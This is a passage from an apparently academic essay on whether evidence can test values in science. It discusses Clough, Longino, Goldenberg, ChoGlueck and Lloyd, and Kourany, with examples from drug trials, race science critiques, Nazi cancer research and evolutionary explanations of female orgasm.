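Anderson gives values a more limited role than this. As Goldenberg quotes her, she holds that value judgements direct researchers to the concepts and methods they need, while evidence helps them judge which answer is more likely to be true. She wants to keep these roles separate so that nobody rigs a study to confirm what they already valued. Under her rule, feminism can lead an archaeologist to look for traces of women's work, but it can't count in favour of the archaeologist's conclusions about them. Clough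 would let it count, provided that the feminist value itself has good support.

### The web of belief

Clough's view descends from that of the American philosopher W. V. Quine, who compared a person's beliefs to a web. Suppose a toxicologist expects a solvent to cause tumours in rats, but none appear. She may conclude that the solvent is safe, that the supplier sent the wrong strain of rat, or that a technician diluted the dose. The result tests her beliefs together, so she has some choice about which to give up. She can easily change beliefs at the edge of the web, close to experience, but she would revise those near the centre, such as arithmetic, last because so many others depend on them.

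The philosopher Lynn Hankinson Nelson includes values in Quine's web of belief, and *Having It All* (Clough 2004) reports that she criticised Quine for refusing to do so. According to Goldenberg, Nelson counts everyday experience, politics and values as part of the evidence for reasonable beliefs, alongside science. In Nelson's account the web also belongs to a community, and the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminism and Empiricism* attributes to her the view that individuals can know things only within a community that has standards of justification.

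A toxicologist who thinks night cleaners tend to exaggerate will probably disregard their reports of headaches. If the headaches turn out to rise and fall with the level of solvent in the air, she has reason to reconsider her views of the solvent and the cleaners, and perhaps why she expected people in that job to exaggerate. Nelson sees no natural boundary at which this rethinking should stop before it reaches her politics.

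Clough sympathises with this but thinks Quine's version of the web invites scepticism. For Quine, observation sentences, such as "there is a cat on the mat", connect a theory to the world because they are tied directly to the stimulation of the speaker's senses. Clough objects that this stimulation is private. Nobody can check whether her senses are right about the cat without relying on them, so a sceptic can ask whether the web as a whole is connected to the world. Clough turns instead to Quine's student Donald Davidson, who connects the sentence to the cat itself.

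### How people learn what "good" means

*A Hasty Retreat From Evidence* (Clough 1998) sets out Davidson's argument about an interpreter who doesn't know the language of the people around her. She notices that they make a certain sound when a bus arrives, and guesses that it means "There's the bus!" The guess works only if she assumes that they usually say this when a bus is there. She has to assume that they are right about most simple things, or she could never work out what any of their words meant. Philosophers call this assumption the principle of charity, though interpreters make it out of necessity rather than kindness.

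Davidson concludes that in the simplest cases, whatever causes a belief also determines what it means, so most of our basic beliefs must be true. Any one of them could be false, but we need many true beliefs to compare it with to detect the mistake.

*Fact/Value Holism, Feminist Philosophy, and Nazi Cancer Research* (Clough 2015) extends the argument to values by comparing "the stove is hot" with "maple syrup on waffles is awesome". A child learns both sentences by noticing when other people say them and what is happening at the time. Learning what a sentence means is learning when it is true, and Clough sees no difference in principle between learning the first sentence and learning the second. More complicated claims build on simple ones, so someone who has learned to call friends honest or dishonest can later judge whether scientists should be honest about who pays them.

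Clough also holds that people can be wrong about values. In her example, calling lint awesome doesn't make it awesome, and a person who says so has probably not learned what the word means, unless he can point to something about lint that others have missed. A colleague tried to do this by observing that bits of cloth come off our clothes and cling together into something new that could, with work, become cloth again, but Clough says she is still not entirely convinced.

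This is a plausible account of how people learn evaluative words, but it proves less than Clough needs. A thermometer can settle a disagreement about whether a stove is hot, but two people can disagree about maple syrup even if they have tasted the same syrup and both speak perfect English. A more serious case is a child who grows up in a village where everyone calls obedient wives good. She learns when to say "she is a good wife" in the same way, by listening carefully to other people. If learning what the sentence means is learning when it is true, she has apparently learned that obedient wives are good.

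Clough can reply that Davidson's theory of meaning does not guarantee that any particular belief is true, and that the child may later meet women whom obedience has made miserable. But then the case against obedience depends on that later evidence. The theory is a reason to expect that such evidence could exist, but it does not specify what the evidence would be.

### The charge against Longino

Clough first used Davidson's argument to criticise Longino and the feminist theorists Evelyn Fox Keller and Sandra Harding. She thinks all three retain a picture of the mind that goes back to Descartes, in which data from the world (the "content") reach us only through a filter of language, culture or politics (the "scheme"). People who accept this picture cannot compare their filter with the unfiltered world, so they can only ask which filter suits their politics. Clough calls this a hasty retreat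 from evidence, because Longino looks for better filters when she could look for better evidence.

One of Clough's examples is Longino's work with Ruth Doell on sex hormones and behaviour. In the linear model, hormones before birth largely determine how people later behave. In the interactionist model, influence runs in both directions, and the brain keeps modifying itself in response to its surroundings and its own activity. Longino argued that feminists should choose the interactionist model for explicitly political reasons, because it allows for self-knowledge and self-determination. Clough answers that the evidence also seems to favour this model, and that Longino herself says it allows for interactions that the linear model can't include. If those interactions occur, a feminist can tell her opponents that the interactionist model is more accurate, which is harder to dismiss than a political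 preference.

She makes a similar point about early stone tools, which Longino thought fitted the hunting account and the gathering account equally well. Feminists have documented a pattern in which theories of human bodies or behaviour that ignored women proved inaccurate. An archaeologist who knows this can expect the hunting account to be inaccurate too, even if the tools themselves provide no evidence against it.

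Probability theory makes the reasoning clearer, though Clough does not use it. By Bayes' theorem,

odds on gathering after seeing the stones = odds before × *P*(stones | gathering) / *P*(stones | hunting).

Two theories can fit the stones equally well without being equally well supported. If the stones are equally likely on both accounts, they leave the odds unchanged, but those odds need not have been even to begin with. If the record of past theories made the gathering account three times as probable as the hunting account before anyone looked at the stones, it is still three times as probable afterwards.

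This is a good reply to Longino, but the odds change because of a fact about past theories. Anyone who learned this history, even a sexist, would have to change their odds, and a feminist who had never heard of it would have no such evidence. Anderson would say that feminist values explain why anyone compiled the record, which then counts as evidence. The record also supports including women in the story more than it supports the gathering account in particular. It may exaggerate the pattern, since feminist critics have had little reason to write about successful theories that ignored women.

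Longino's defenders say that Clough has misunderstood her, because the gap between data and hypothesis is a logical gap between two claims, not a metaphysical gap between the mind and the world. Longino (1996) locates it between descriptions of data and explanatory hypotheses, which differ in content. The mother in the measles example sees the red spots, but she needs a further belief to conclude anything from them. She would need it even if Davidson had refuted every sceptic, because knowing that most of our plain beliefs are true doesn't tell us what causes red spots. Clough herself accepts that, from the point of view of ordinary people, two conflicting theories might still be equally well supported.

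The reply seems right about the metaphysics, but it doesn't answer the complaint about evidence. Even if the gap Longino describes is merely logical, she could still be too quick to fill it with politics. *Beyond Epistemology*, a review of Clough's 2003 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, reports that Clough advises feminists to abandon epistemology for local questions about particular theories. The hormone example shows why that advice is attractive.

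### Counting a value's successes

The philosopher Miriam Solomon objected in 2012 that nobody has shown feminist values to be well confirmed, which would require showing that they do better than sexist values across a range of subjects. In a passage that Clough quotes, Solomon complains that nobody has even started to work out how to count a value's successes and failures and combine them into a total. Suppose feminism led to one major discovery about primates and two failed studies in psychology, while another value led to five modest successes. We have no agreed way to add these up, or to decide how much of the credit for the primate discovery belongs to feminism and how much to better methods of observation.

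Clough replies that Solomon has chosen the wrong values. Solomon's examples include a preference for holistic theories over reductive ones and for democratic decision-making in science. Clough finds these too general to test, or even to connect clearly with feminism. The values in the divorce study were more specific. They included the claims that women, like men, can't be adequately defined by their relationships to spouses and children alone, and that both women and men can have needs and desires that concern something other than home and family. Psychologists have long tested such claims, and Clough cites Carol Tavris's 1992 review of the research. Many of us also know women who wanted more than family life, or who eagerly took the opportunity for it when it came.

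She expects readers to protest that these are plain facts, not values. She answers that they look that way only because the evidence for them is so good. Accuracy and simplicity are so widely accepted, she adds, that people were surprised when Longino called them values.

This deals with part of the objection, because evidence can accumulate for a claim about what women want. But Clough also says that feminist values are generally better supported than sexist ones, and Solomon says nobody knows how to calculate that kind of overall support.

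The objection about plain facts is also stronger than Clough allows. If a man says women have no interests outside the home, psychologists can show he is wrong. A more careful traditionalist may accept that many mothers want careers and still think they should put their families first. Most of us sometimes make the same distinction between what people want and what they should do. A father of three small children may long to sail round the world alone, but few people would say his longing settles whether he should go.

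### Commitments that should not change

Linda Alcoff argues in a 2006 response to Anderson that some values shouldn't be open to testing. She accepts that feminism rests partly on beliefs about women's lives that will need revising. But she asks what facts could lead us to revise the commitment to respect women's self-determination, or to value their interests and bodily integrity as highly as anyone else's, and says that for this "we need a value commitment that is not revisable".

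Clough argues that people become feminists through experience. They ran into arbitrary restrictions, talked with others about them, and learned that ignoring women's points of view led to hypocrisy, false beliefs about people's lives and less human flourishing. Their values are now connected to so many other beliefs that they could not all be false unless much of what we know were also false. This explains why the values feel unshakeable, as factual beliefs can too. A man who holds up his hand and says "here is a hand" is making a factual claim that he would hardly ever be willing to withdraw.

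Clough also thinks that feminists have gained from correcting their values, citing Betty Friedan as an example. In the 1960s Friedan claimed that women needed to leave the home and see themselves as breadwinners to be free from oppression. The writer bell hooks pointed out that many women of colour already worked outside their homes as breadwinners and were still oppressed. In Clough's terms, Friedan's claim was empirically weak because it left out these women's experience, and feminists have since had to take account of race, disability, class, sexual identity and age.

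However, the claim hooks refuted was about what would free women. Her evidence was a problem for Friedan because they both wanted women to be free. Someone who didn't care whether women of colour were oppressed could have accepted everything hooks said about their working lives without changing what he wanted for them. The example therefore fits Alcoff's view at least as well as Clough's, since only the belief about how to reach the goal changed.

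How feminists acquired the goal does not make it testable either. People learn arithmetic by counting things, but if a child counts seven apples and then five more and gets eleven, we correct the child rather than revise arithmetic.

Alcoff's position also has a drawback. If a traditionalist declares that a father's authority is not open to revision, Alcoff has no grounds to object that the traditionalist ignores evidence. It would be better to hold a commitment firmly and still be able to say what would count against it. Clough recommends something like this, but she doesn't name an observation that would count against valuing women's interests as highly as men's, and it is hard to think of one.

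### Rushton and the rival models

In a 2008 article with Bill Loges, Clough argued that racist value judgements are objectively false beliefs about the world. The article's main target was Philippe Rushton, a Canadian psychologist who offered evolutionary explanations of differences between races and who, Clough says, took part in white nationalist causes.

Yap questioned the argument in 2016, saying that no single fact can settle the dispute about race and IQ. Both sides can accept the same test scores and disagree about whether heredity or culture explains them better. Problems may build up for the hereditary model, but someone can keep believing it against the evidence without mishandling that evidence. As in Quine's web of belief, each side can protect its model by adjusting other beliefs.

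Clough replies that the questions are complicated but have answers, and that Rushton handled the evidence badly. Rushton used everyday racial categories and compared the IQ scores of "Orientals" and "Blacks" as if the two groups had faced equivalent racism. If they hadn't, the comparison can't separate the effects of heredity from those of racism.

Rushton also claimed that Black people and white people had evolved different ways of raising children. He relied on a pattern in some animal species, where producing more gametes (eggs or sperm) goes with less care for the young. To reach his conclusion from there, he needed to show four things:

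- the pattern in animals is relevant to human behaviour;
- it actually holds among humans;
- it results from different evolutionary strategies;
- racial category determines which strategy a person has.

Clough judges that Rushton established none of these claims. She adds that where parental care does differ, the evidence points to local conditions such as poverty and violence. This is a convincing answer to Yap's first point. Researchers can adjust a model to fit an awkward result, but each adjustment adds a claim that needs its own support, and Rushton had too little support for his original claims.

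Yap also argues that people rarely change their values even when the evidence is against them, so Clough's account overstates how open-minded they are. Research on political disputes supports Yap. The psychologists Lord, Ross and Lepper found in 1979 that showing the same evidence to both sides can push them further apart.

Clough answers that people cling to factual beliefs as well, and she compares Rushton with the astronomer Tycho Brahe, who died believing that the earth was at the centre of the universe. The comparison is unfair to Brahe, because his mistake was reasonable. He died in 1601, before astronomers had telescopes, when nobody could detect the slight shift in the stars' positions that a moving earth should produce.

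Clough's better evidence is a 2017 study of "science curiosity" by Dan Kahan and colleagues. People who scored high on this trait preferred surprising information, even when it went against their political side's views, and the researchers found such people across party lines. Clough thinks teachers can cultivate the trait. But the information in the study concerned the state of the scientific evidence. A person can be curious about climate data and never reconsider what she thinks we owe future generations. The study gives some hope that people will correct the factual beliefs behind their values, but it provides little evidence about whether they will then change those values.

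Clough also says that she is setting a standard for scientists, not predicting that they will meet it. That is fair, since a test can be good even if many people refuse to take it.

### Cancer research under the Nazis

If facts and values belong to one web, terrible values should damage the factual beliefs around them. The philosopher Janet Kourany offered German cancer research under the Nazis as a case where this didn't happen. The science largely met the usual standards of evidence while the politics were monstrous, so she concluded that science needs moral standards as well.

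Clough draws on the historian Robert Proctor to argue that the science was weaker than it looks. The Nazis favoured prevention and screening over basic research, as many experts do now, but an important reason was that they had driven out the basic researchers. At the Charité hospital's cancer institute in Berlin, 12 of the 13 researchers lost their jobs. About one in eight German physicians had Jewish ancestry, and a 1938 ban stopped Jewish physicians from treating anyone but other Jews. So many patients had to change doctors that the director of Nuremberg's cancer registry said parts of it would be difficult to continue. Clough credits the strongest work, on cancers caused by people's jobs and surroundings, to earlier trade unions and socialists.

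These facts show that antisemitism harmed cancer research. They are weaker evidence that a false value leads to errors in related beliefs, because a government that sacked 12 of 13 researchers to save money would have done much the same damage. Clough's treatment of the strong work also makes her thesis hard to refute. If she attributes whatever the Nazis did well to someone else's values, it isn't clear what Nazi research could count as evidence against her thesis.

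### Values that outlive their facts

Even if Clough is right about every fact in the Rushton case, a white nationalist who had relied on Rushton could drop the claims about intelligence and keep his value. He could still want a country run for white people because they are his people. He would probably persuade fewer others, since he would have to defend racial hierarchy as a bare preference, which few people do.

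Conversely, if a careful study did find a hereditary difference in average test scores between two groups, nobody committed to equality should conclude that members of the lower-scoring group deserve fewer rights. Clough could reply that anti-racism has many other supports, such as the evidence that people of every race suffer when others humiliate them and want to run their own lives. That evidence is overwhelming, but it supports equal rights only if similar suffering deserves similar concern whoever feels it, which white nationalists deny.

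Clough's best reply comes from Quine's point that no factual hypothesis is tested in isolation either. A toxicologist can go on believing that a solvent is harmful despite contrary results if she is willing to blame the supplier, the technician and the microscope in turn, and we still call her belief testable. So a value isn't untestable just because someone can protect it by changing other beliefs.

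The reply succeeds against anyone who thinks that evidence has no bearing on values. But the toxicologist has to keep finding new faults to blame, and her colleagues can check the rats, the dose and the lenses, whereas the white nationalist who falls back on "they are my people" makes no further claim that anyone can check. He may still be a hypocrite, since he would be outraged if another country ranked his own children by ancestry, and Clough counts hypocrisy as evidence against a value. Pointing this out could change his mind, but only if he accepts that the same rule should apply to his children and everyone else's.

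## Whether testing values requires a community

Anderson and Clough argue that experience can count for or against values. If they are right, a doctor working alone can check the values she relies on with the methods she already uses to check facts. Goldenberg therefore thinks the doctor doesn't need a diverse community of critics.

Goldenberg came to this view through a dispute over evidence-based medicine, a movement that since the early 1990s has asked doctors to base treatment on published research instead of habit and the opinions of senior colleagues. A few doctors and health scientists objected that research alone never settles a decision. One of them, Shahar, argued in 1997 that no rule of logic determines whether one huge trial is enough or three smaller ones are needed. He concluded that there is enough evidence "whenever the mind of a doctor decides so".

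Goldenberg thinks these critics were right about the gap between data and hypothesis but wrong to despair over it. They had noticed that values affect how doctors read data. Following Intemann, she distinguishes this from the claim that a value can give a doctor a good reason to read data in a particular way. If some values can do that, a doctor who relies on them may still be able to justify her decision.

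### A trial with a weak comparison

Goldenberg imagines a physician who is treating an elderly woman and has heard that a new drug works better than the standard one. The physician finds a trial that looks sound. The researchers assigned patients to the two drugs at random, blinded the trial properly, included women, and reported a result significant at the usual 5% level. The women in the trial were somewhat younger than the physician's patient and did not have her other illnesses, but the trial is the best evidence the physician can find.

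Then she notices that the comparison group received only 250 mg of the standard drug. In her experience, patients respond well to 300 mg or more. She reads in the small print that the lead researcher holds grants from the new drug's manufacturer, which also helped fund the trial. The physician knows of a 2003 review by Lexchin and colleagues which, as Goldenberg reports, found that company-sponsored trials were four times as likely to favour the company's product, even though they tended to score higher for methodological rigour than publicly funded ones. She suspects that the low dose made the new drug look better than it is, and prescribes the standard drug.

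Invented numbers can illustrate how much the funding should matter to the physician. Suppose an independent trial favours a new drug 80% of the time if the drug is better and 15% if it isn't. A sponsored trial favours it 90% of the time if it is better and 60% if it isn't. If the physician starts out thinking the drug is as likely as not to be better, a favourable independent trial should raise her estimate to 0.80/(0.80 + 0.15), or about 84%. A favourable sponsored trial should raise it only to 0.90/(0.90 + 0.60), or 60%.

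The funding alone is a reason to discount the result, but not to ignore it. The dose is a better reason to ignore it, because the physician wants to know whether the new drug beats 300 mg of the old one, and the researchers didn't test that.

Goldenberg concludes that the physician made a reasonable decision without consulting an ideal community. The physician's distrust of industry trials rested on an empirical claim, which new data could undermine. It also led her to read the trial more closely without settling in advance what she would find, so Goldenberg thinks the physician satisfied Anderson's rule against predetermined conclusions. Waiting for a better community would have been hopeless anyway because, as Goldenberg reports, drug companies fund 60–70% of the expensive randomised trials on which evidence-based medicine relies, and they often keep their research away from the usual channels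 of scientific discussion.

The decision seems reasonable. The physician may have been as open-minded as Goldenberg says, but that depends on how she read the evidence for the standard drug, which the story leaves out. Companies may well have paid for the standard drug's trials too. If she took those trials on trust and searched only the new drug's trial for faults, she was making it hard for the new drug to come out better.

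The case is also less clearly about values than Goldenberg suggests. A shareholder in the drug company could agree that sponsored trials tend to favor the sponsor's product, and welcome it. He differs from the physician because she believes the patient's health matters more than the company's sales, and nothing she read that afternoon tested that belief.

### What the physician owes to other people

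ChoGlueck and Lloyd (2023) ask where the physician got her knowledge of the drug industry. She could read about the researcher's grants because journals require authors to disclose their funding, a rule that grew out of complaints about conflicts of interest. Her profession taught her what a significant result is. Other scientists had reviewed the trial before she saw it, and she could know about the bias because others had compared sponsored trials with independent ones.

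ChoGlueck and Lloyd cite research on SSRIs, a class of antidepressants, in which companies left unfavourable studies unpublished and failed to report suicidal behaviour. Critics from outside medicine, including lawyers and journalists, had to help document the harm. A physician who now reads an antidepressant trial with suspicion relies on these critics' work, even if she reads it alone.

ChoGlueck and Lloyd therefore think that Goldenberg has presented two parts of one process as alternatives. Critics bring assumptions into the open, researchers collect evidence about them, and individuals use that evidence to make decisions. Longino never asked doctors to wait for the community's judgment before prescribing. She also did not want the community to settle values by what Goldenberg calls a "democratic vote", since her norms forbid a majority from simply outvoting its critics.

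Goldenberg concedes much of this. She says that even a flawed scientific community can evaluate empirical claims if "certain safeguards" protect open discussion. Such safeguards would be much like Longino's norms. In a footnote, she adds that without a community of feminist researchers, it might not have occurred to anyone to study divorce as an opportunity for women. ChoGlueck and Lloyd suggest that by 2021 she was giving social processes more weight.

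These concessions make the disagreement smaller than it first appeared. The physician needed other people's work but not their permission, and the community that helped her was far from ideal. It had let companies pay for most of the important trials, which violates Longino's norm against consensus shaped by economic power, yet it still gave her enough evidence to work with.

There is a stronger reason to think Goldenberg's physician needs critics as well as sources. Another doctor who distrusts vaccines could follow the same steps and feel just as justified. He reads the same review about industry funding, looks closely at a vaccine trial, finds something odd about the control group, and advises his patients against the vaccine. There may be a good reason for the control group's design that any specialist could explain. Goldenberg could rightly say that it is still evidence that proves him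 wrong, but he has already looked at the evidence and thinks it supports him. He is unlikely to find his mistake until he talks to someone who doesn't share his suspicion.

Even a careful reader can miss a bias that affects a whole field. Holman and Bruner describe how companies helped researchers whose honestly chosen methods favoured the companies' heart drugs. Such a bias can grow quickly. Suppose that half the laboratories in a field judge heart drugs by whether they steady the heartbeat, and half by how long patients live. A company's drugs do well on the heartbeat measure, so it funds only the laboratories that use it, and each of them publishes three times as many papers as each of the others. If universities hire each new generation of researchers in proportion to papers published, the share of the field using the heartbeat measure grows from 50% to 75% after one generation, 90% after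 two and about 96% after three.

A physician who read these papers might find no weak doses or missing results, because each laboratory would have done what it said it did. ChoGlueck and Lloyd worry that Goldenberg's emphasis on individual judgement asks too little of the medical community, which they think should make researchers less dependent on industry money. This is a little unfair, since she says only that the difficulty of building a better community should not stop doctors from trying smaller remedies, although those remedies would not have worked in this case.

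Brown points out that communities miss things too. Usually only a handful of scientists peer review a paper, and people who invent their data sometimes go undetected for years. A scientist's value judgement can influence public policy before any critic notices it. Brown thinks that something like Longino's norms should guide the design of scientific institutions, because they protect against one person's failures of imagination. But he thinks individual scientists also have to examine their own values. That seems right, because the physician was the last person who could have caught the weak dose before it affected her patient.

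### What Longino wrote

Part of the disagreement is about what Longino wrote in *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990). She writes that contextual values "may not be subject to empirical confirmation or disconfirmation" (p. 75). Goldenberg quotes this and infers that, for Longino, scientists cannot examine background assumptions empirically in the way they examine data. ChoGlueck and Lloyd object that Goldenberg has misread "may not be" as "are not".

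They point to page 183, where Longino says that some background assumptions have conceptual, metaphysical or normative aspects that strict empirical criteria can't assess, while others "may be subject to fairly straightforward empirical assessment". She adds that it is worth studying arguments that use factual hypotheses to support or undermine claims about values.

Longino's example is the research on mathematical ability. Studies of how teachers treated boys and girls had already undermined the assumption that both were equally prepared for the tests. Researchers had also assumed there is only one kind of mathematical ability, but nobody had investigated this systematically. Longino remarks that leaving this assumption unchallenged served the interests of people who already had a reputation for being good at mathematics. ChoGlueck and Lloyd take her to mean that whether an assumption is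 testable depends partly on which studies exist. Critics who spell out an untested assumption may make it possible to test it later.

Page 183 shows that Goldenberg was wrong about background assumptions in general, but her complaint is stronger if limited to values. The assumption that failed in Longino's example was a factual one about what went on in classrooms. Longino doesn't mention any observation that would count against a headmaster who simply cares more about boys' mathematics.

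Longino also did not think that tests could replace critics. In the case of mathematics teaching, somebody had to doubt that boys and girls received the same lessons before it made sense to check.

### Values as guides to questions

ChoGlueck and Lloyd agree with Clough and Goldenberg that evidence can count against a value, but they think it usually does so indirectly. They describe values as heuristics, guides that help people search without guaranteeing what they will find. They take the idea from Longino, who wrote in 2008 that values have "heuristic but not probative power", meaning that a value can lead a scientist to evidence but can't prove her hypothesis.

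On this account, a value influences research mainly through the questions people ask, because the wording of a question limits what can count as an answer, as it did in the research on divorce. ChoGlueck and Lloyd judge a value by its fruitfulness, which depends largely on whether the questions it suggests lead to precise models that observation supports.

They also judge a value in a particular use. They trace medical researchers' old habit of testing treatments mainly on white men to a preference for simplicity, which also helped researchers run many successful trials. Researchers now value diversity in their samples, so they recruit people who better represent the population and compare results between groups. Simplicity proved a poor guide to choosing patients, but a statistician might still have good reason to prefer a simple model of the results.

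ChoGlueck and Lloyd compare values to scientific models. Nobody can completely confirm a model of the climate, but scientists can learn which purposes it serves well. The comparison explains how a value could have a good record in one field and a bad one in another. It also lowers expectations, since forecasting rainfall well doesn't make a model right for everything else.

Brown reached a similar view in 2020 by asking what function values and evidence have in an inquiry. In his account, something counts as evidence because of its role in the inquiry, whatever kind of thing it is. When scientists announced in 2011 that they had observed particles travelling faster than light, most physicists treated well-established theory as evidence against the result. They were right to do so, because a technical fault turned out to have caused the result.

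Brown allows that values can occasionally serve as evidence. If someone dislikes the taste of an unfamiliar plant, that is some evidence that it isn't good to eat. A psychologist who records an act as "violence" is both describing it and making a value judgement, and both become part of her data. But evidence normally supports or undermines a claim about how things are, while values give people reasons for deciding what to do when they are uncertain. Brown therefore calls the phrase "values as evidence", taken strictly, an equivocation between different functions.

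The solvent plant shows why the distinction matters. A toxicologist who cares about the night cleaners has a reason to measure the air after ten o'clock. The meter reading is evidence about the air, and her concern for the cleaners does not raise a low reading. Brown mainly objects that Clough's single web of facts and values has too little structure to distinguish good uses of a value from bad ones. He thinks a value's past successes are relevant to judging it but not decisive.

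### Twenty-one explanations of female orgasm

ChoGlueck and the philosopher of biology Elisabeth Lloyd take their main example from Lloyd's 2005 book. Evolutionary biologists have found it hard to explain why women have orgasms, since women can conceive without them. Lloyd examined 21 proposed explanations, 20 of which treated female orgasm as an adaptation, meaning a trait that spread because it helped individuals leave more offspring.

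Lloyd found that three assumptions had led researchers to overlook relevant data:

- androcentrism, or looking at sex only from a male point of view;
- human uniqueness, or stressing what separates humans from their close evolutionary relatives;
- a focus on procreation, so that only intercourse between a man and a woman that could produce a child mattered to evolution.

Some researchers were also what she calls ardent adaptationists, committed to finding a function for every trait. They used different standards of evidence from most evolutionary biologists, who also consider other explanations, such as a trait being a by-product of development.

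Many of the explanations claimed that orgasm strengthens the bond between a woman and her partner. Nearly all of these assumed that women have orgasms during intercourse 90 to 100% of the time, which sexologists knew to be false. More recent figures are far lower. Shirazi and colleagues reported in 2018 that women have orgasms 21–30% of the time during intercourse without additional stimulation. A 2020 review by Mahar and colleagues cites estimates suggesting that only 4–18% of women reliably have orgasms from penetration alone.

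Two further explanations relied on competition between the sperm of different men. Lloyd objected that men have none of the ten features that biologists associate with sperm competition, and that the statistics in the only experiment were extremely poor.

The anthropologist Donald Symons had proposed the remaining explanation in 1979. Early male and female embryos develop from the same basic plan. Natural selection maintains the structures behind orgasm in males, where they help with reproduction. Females develop these structures too because they begin to form so early. Men have nipples for much the same reason. On this theory, female orgasm is a by-product or, as Lloyd prefers to call it, a bonus.

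Symons's theory was supported by several kinds of evidence and did not depend on the assumptions that had undermined the other theories. It holds that female orgasm has no reproductive function, so it does not require that women reliably have orgasms during intercourse or that those who have more orgasms have more children. Lloyd concluded that the theory was the best supported of the 21 and deserved more research, but added that someone might still discover a function for female orgasm.

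Later research has mostly supported Lloyd. All 20 rival theories depended on a link between how often women have orgasms and how many children they have. The geneticists Zietsch and Santtila looked for one in two studies of twins, published in 2011 and 2013, and found none. This is a serious problem for the rival theories, but it may not refute them, because many women now use contraception and a trait that once led to more children might no longer do so. ChoGlueck and Lloyd say that recent scientific reviews treat the by-product theory, which biologists had neglected for decades, as an equal contender. That is progress for the theory, but it also means that the field hasn't settled on it.

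Lloyd co-wrote the 2023 paper, which presents her own book as a success for Longino's approach, and she helped write some of the later studies it cites in support, so readers should allow for possible bias. Zietsch and Santtila, who worked independently of her, are a better source. They said in 2011 that her "provocative book" had recently intensified the debate.

The philosopher Miriam Solomon sees Lloyd's book as ordinary scientific self-correction, in which bias produces bad science and better evidence removes it. ChoGlueck and Lloyd reply that communities decide which questions to ask and what counts as a good answer, and that feminist criticism changed the questions. Solomon is right that any biologist would accept the kind of evidence that defeated the pair-bond theories. But sexologists already had much of that evidence, and it made little difference until someone with different values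 asked why evolutionary biologists weren't using it. Lloyd could do much of this alone, but only with data that others had collected, and geneticists then had to check what she could not.

It is harder to draw conclusions about particular values from this case, because the book in which Symons proposed the best-supported theory was androcentric. Some feminists disliked the theory, partly because it seemed to treat women's orgasms as a copy of men's and to devalue women's experience. Lloyd answered that how a trait evolved doesn't make it less valuable to people. So androcentrism contributed to many bad theories but didn't prevent Symons from finding a good one. Feminism led some people to reject his theory and Lloyd to revive it. Solomon had complained that nobody knows how to add up a value's successes and failures, and it would be difficult to do so here.

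ChoGlueck and Lloyd accept that this case did not test any single value in isolation, because androcentrism, the focus on procreation and adaptationism reinforced each other. They claim only that evidence can count against a value "limitedly and indirectly" in general, and more strongly when researchers use the value in a specific area. The case supports that claim, because androcentrism was a bad guide for researchers who wanted to know why women have orgasms.

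### Whether fruitfulness can rank values

ChoGlueck and Lloyd go further, saying that Longino's approach can provide empirical grounds for excluding sexism and other oppressive values from science. This would answer critics who think the approach has to welcome Nazis. Lloyd's case gives biologists a good reason to stop relying on androcentrism when they study female sexuality. It is less clear how such a case could support a general ranking of values.

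In Lloyd's case, the two sides were asking the same question and broadly agreed on what would count as evidence. In such cases, a biologist can compare how well different values guided research without first deciding which discoveries are important. Even a biologist who cares only about men should be unhappy if his theory of female orgasm depends on a false belief about how often women have orgasms.

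Often, though, people with different values study different things. Suppose one research team at the solvent plant cares most about profits and makes ten well-supported findings about cheaper ventilation, while another cares most about the cleaners and makes four about their health. If every finding counts equally, concern for profits is the more fruitful value, by 10 to 4. If a health finding counts three times as much as a ventilation finding, concern for the cleaners is more fruitful, by 12 to 10. The order changes once a health finding counts for more than 2.5 ventilation findings, and neither team can discover the correct weight by doing more research on ventilation or health.

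ChoGlueck and Lloyd don't try to avoid such weights. Their idea of fruitfulness includes social as well as empirical success, and they speak of "interested inquiry", in which values lead people to knowledge about the parts of life that matter to them. One of their examples is a 2014 study by Garcia and colleagues, including Lloyd, which found that with a familiar partner, heterosexual men had orgasms 86% of the time, lesbian women 75% and heterosexual women 62%. The difference between the two groups of women suggests that anatomy is not the main reason heterosexual women have fewer orgasms than men. ChoGlueck and Lloyd regard this as valuable knowledge because they want a world in which people of every gender and sexuality can enjoy sex without shame.

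That is a good reason to value the study, but it is a moral one. A traditionalist who thinks that sex is for having children could accept all three percentages and still see no point in collecting them. Telling him that feminism is the more fruitful value won't persuade him, because he doesn't agree that these are the results to look for.

ChoGlueck and Lloyd could leave out moral importance and count only how much well-supported knowledge a value produces. The results would then be easier to agree on, but less useful for deciding which values scientists ought to hold. For example, a government that wanted a deadlier nerve gas might fund excellent research on how nerves signal to muscles, and doctors might later use that research to treat patients. The government's wish to kill people would count as very fruitful by this measure, though nobody should adopt it for that reason.

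## Choosing values by ethical argument or by public deliberation

Several philosophers want scientists to select values by asking which ones they can morally defend or which ones the public accepts. Most people would judge a government's wish for a deadlier nerve gas on similar grounds. They would condemn it no matter how much good science it led to, because they think the wish is wrong.

Their proposals are answers to a problem that Bennett Holman and Torsten Wilholt named in *The new demarcation problem* (2022). The old demarcation problem, which Karl Popper made famous, was how to tell science from pseudoscience. The new one is how to tell legitimate influences of values on science from illegitimate ones. Holman and Wilholt sort the answers into five types, which Resnik and Elliott (2023) summarise in *Science, Values, and the New Demarcation Problem*:

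- Axiological answers require the right values.
- Functionalist answers require values to keep to a proper role. Heather Douglas, for example, lets them affect how much evidence a scientist demands, but never lets them stand in for evidence.
- Consequentialist answers require values to help science achieve the right aims or effects.
- Coordinative answers require scientists and their audiences to know what to expect of each other, for instance through fixed conventions or disclosure of values.
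- Systemic answers, such as Longino's, require a community that criticises values well.

Douglas's rule limits the role values may play in research, but it leaves open which values should guide research choices. Taken alone, it would let a toxicologist who owns shares in the solvent plant demand near certainty before she reports a harm, as long as she doesn't treat her shares as evidence that the solvent is safe. Resnik and Elliott similarly object that companies have biased research by choosing convenient designs and withholding results, without anyone offering profit as a reason to believe a hypothesis.

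### Ethical argument

Janet Kourany holds that science should follow values that people reach through ethical reasoning. She used Nazi cancer research to argue that good evidence isn't enough, but she still requires it, so a scientist who invented data to promote equality would fail her test. She concludes that scientists should not study how race, genetics and intelligence are related, because such research could have racist implications.

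Under this proposal, values are chosen by the best argument rather than by vote, so a prejudiced or misinformed majority has no direct power over research. In practice, scientists, ethicists and the committees they sit on would probably make the decision. Kourany can also give a reason to prefer the feminist economist's values to those of the economist who ranks husbands' careers first, as Longino's critics wanted.

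A divided public is a bigger problem for her proposal. Resnik and Elliott point out that people disagree about justice itself, since some are egalitarians, some libertarians and some utilitarians. They fear that science would become politicised and lose the public's trust if it were tied to one side.

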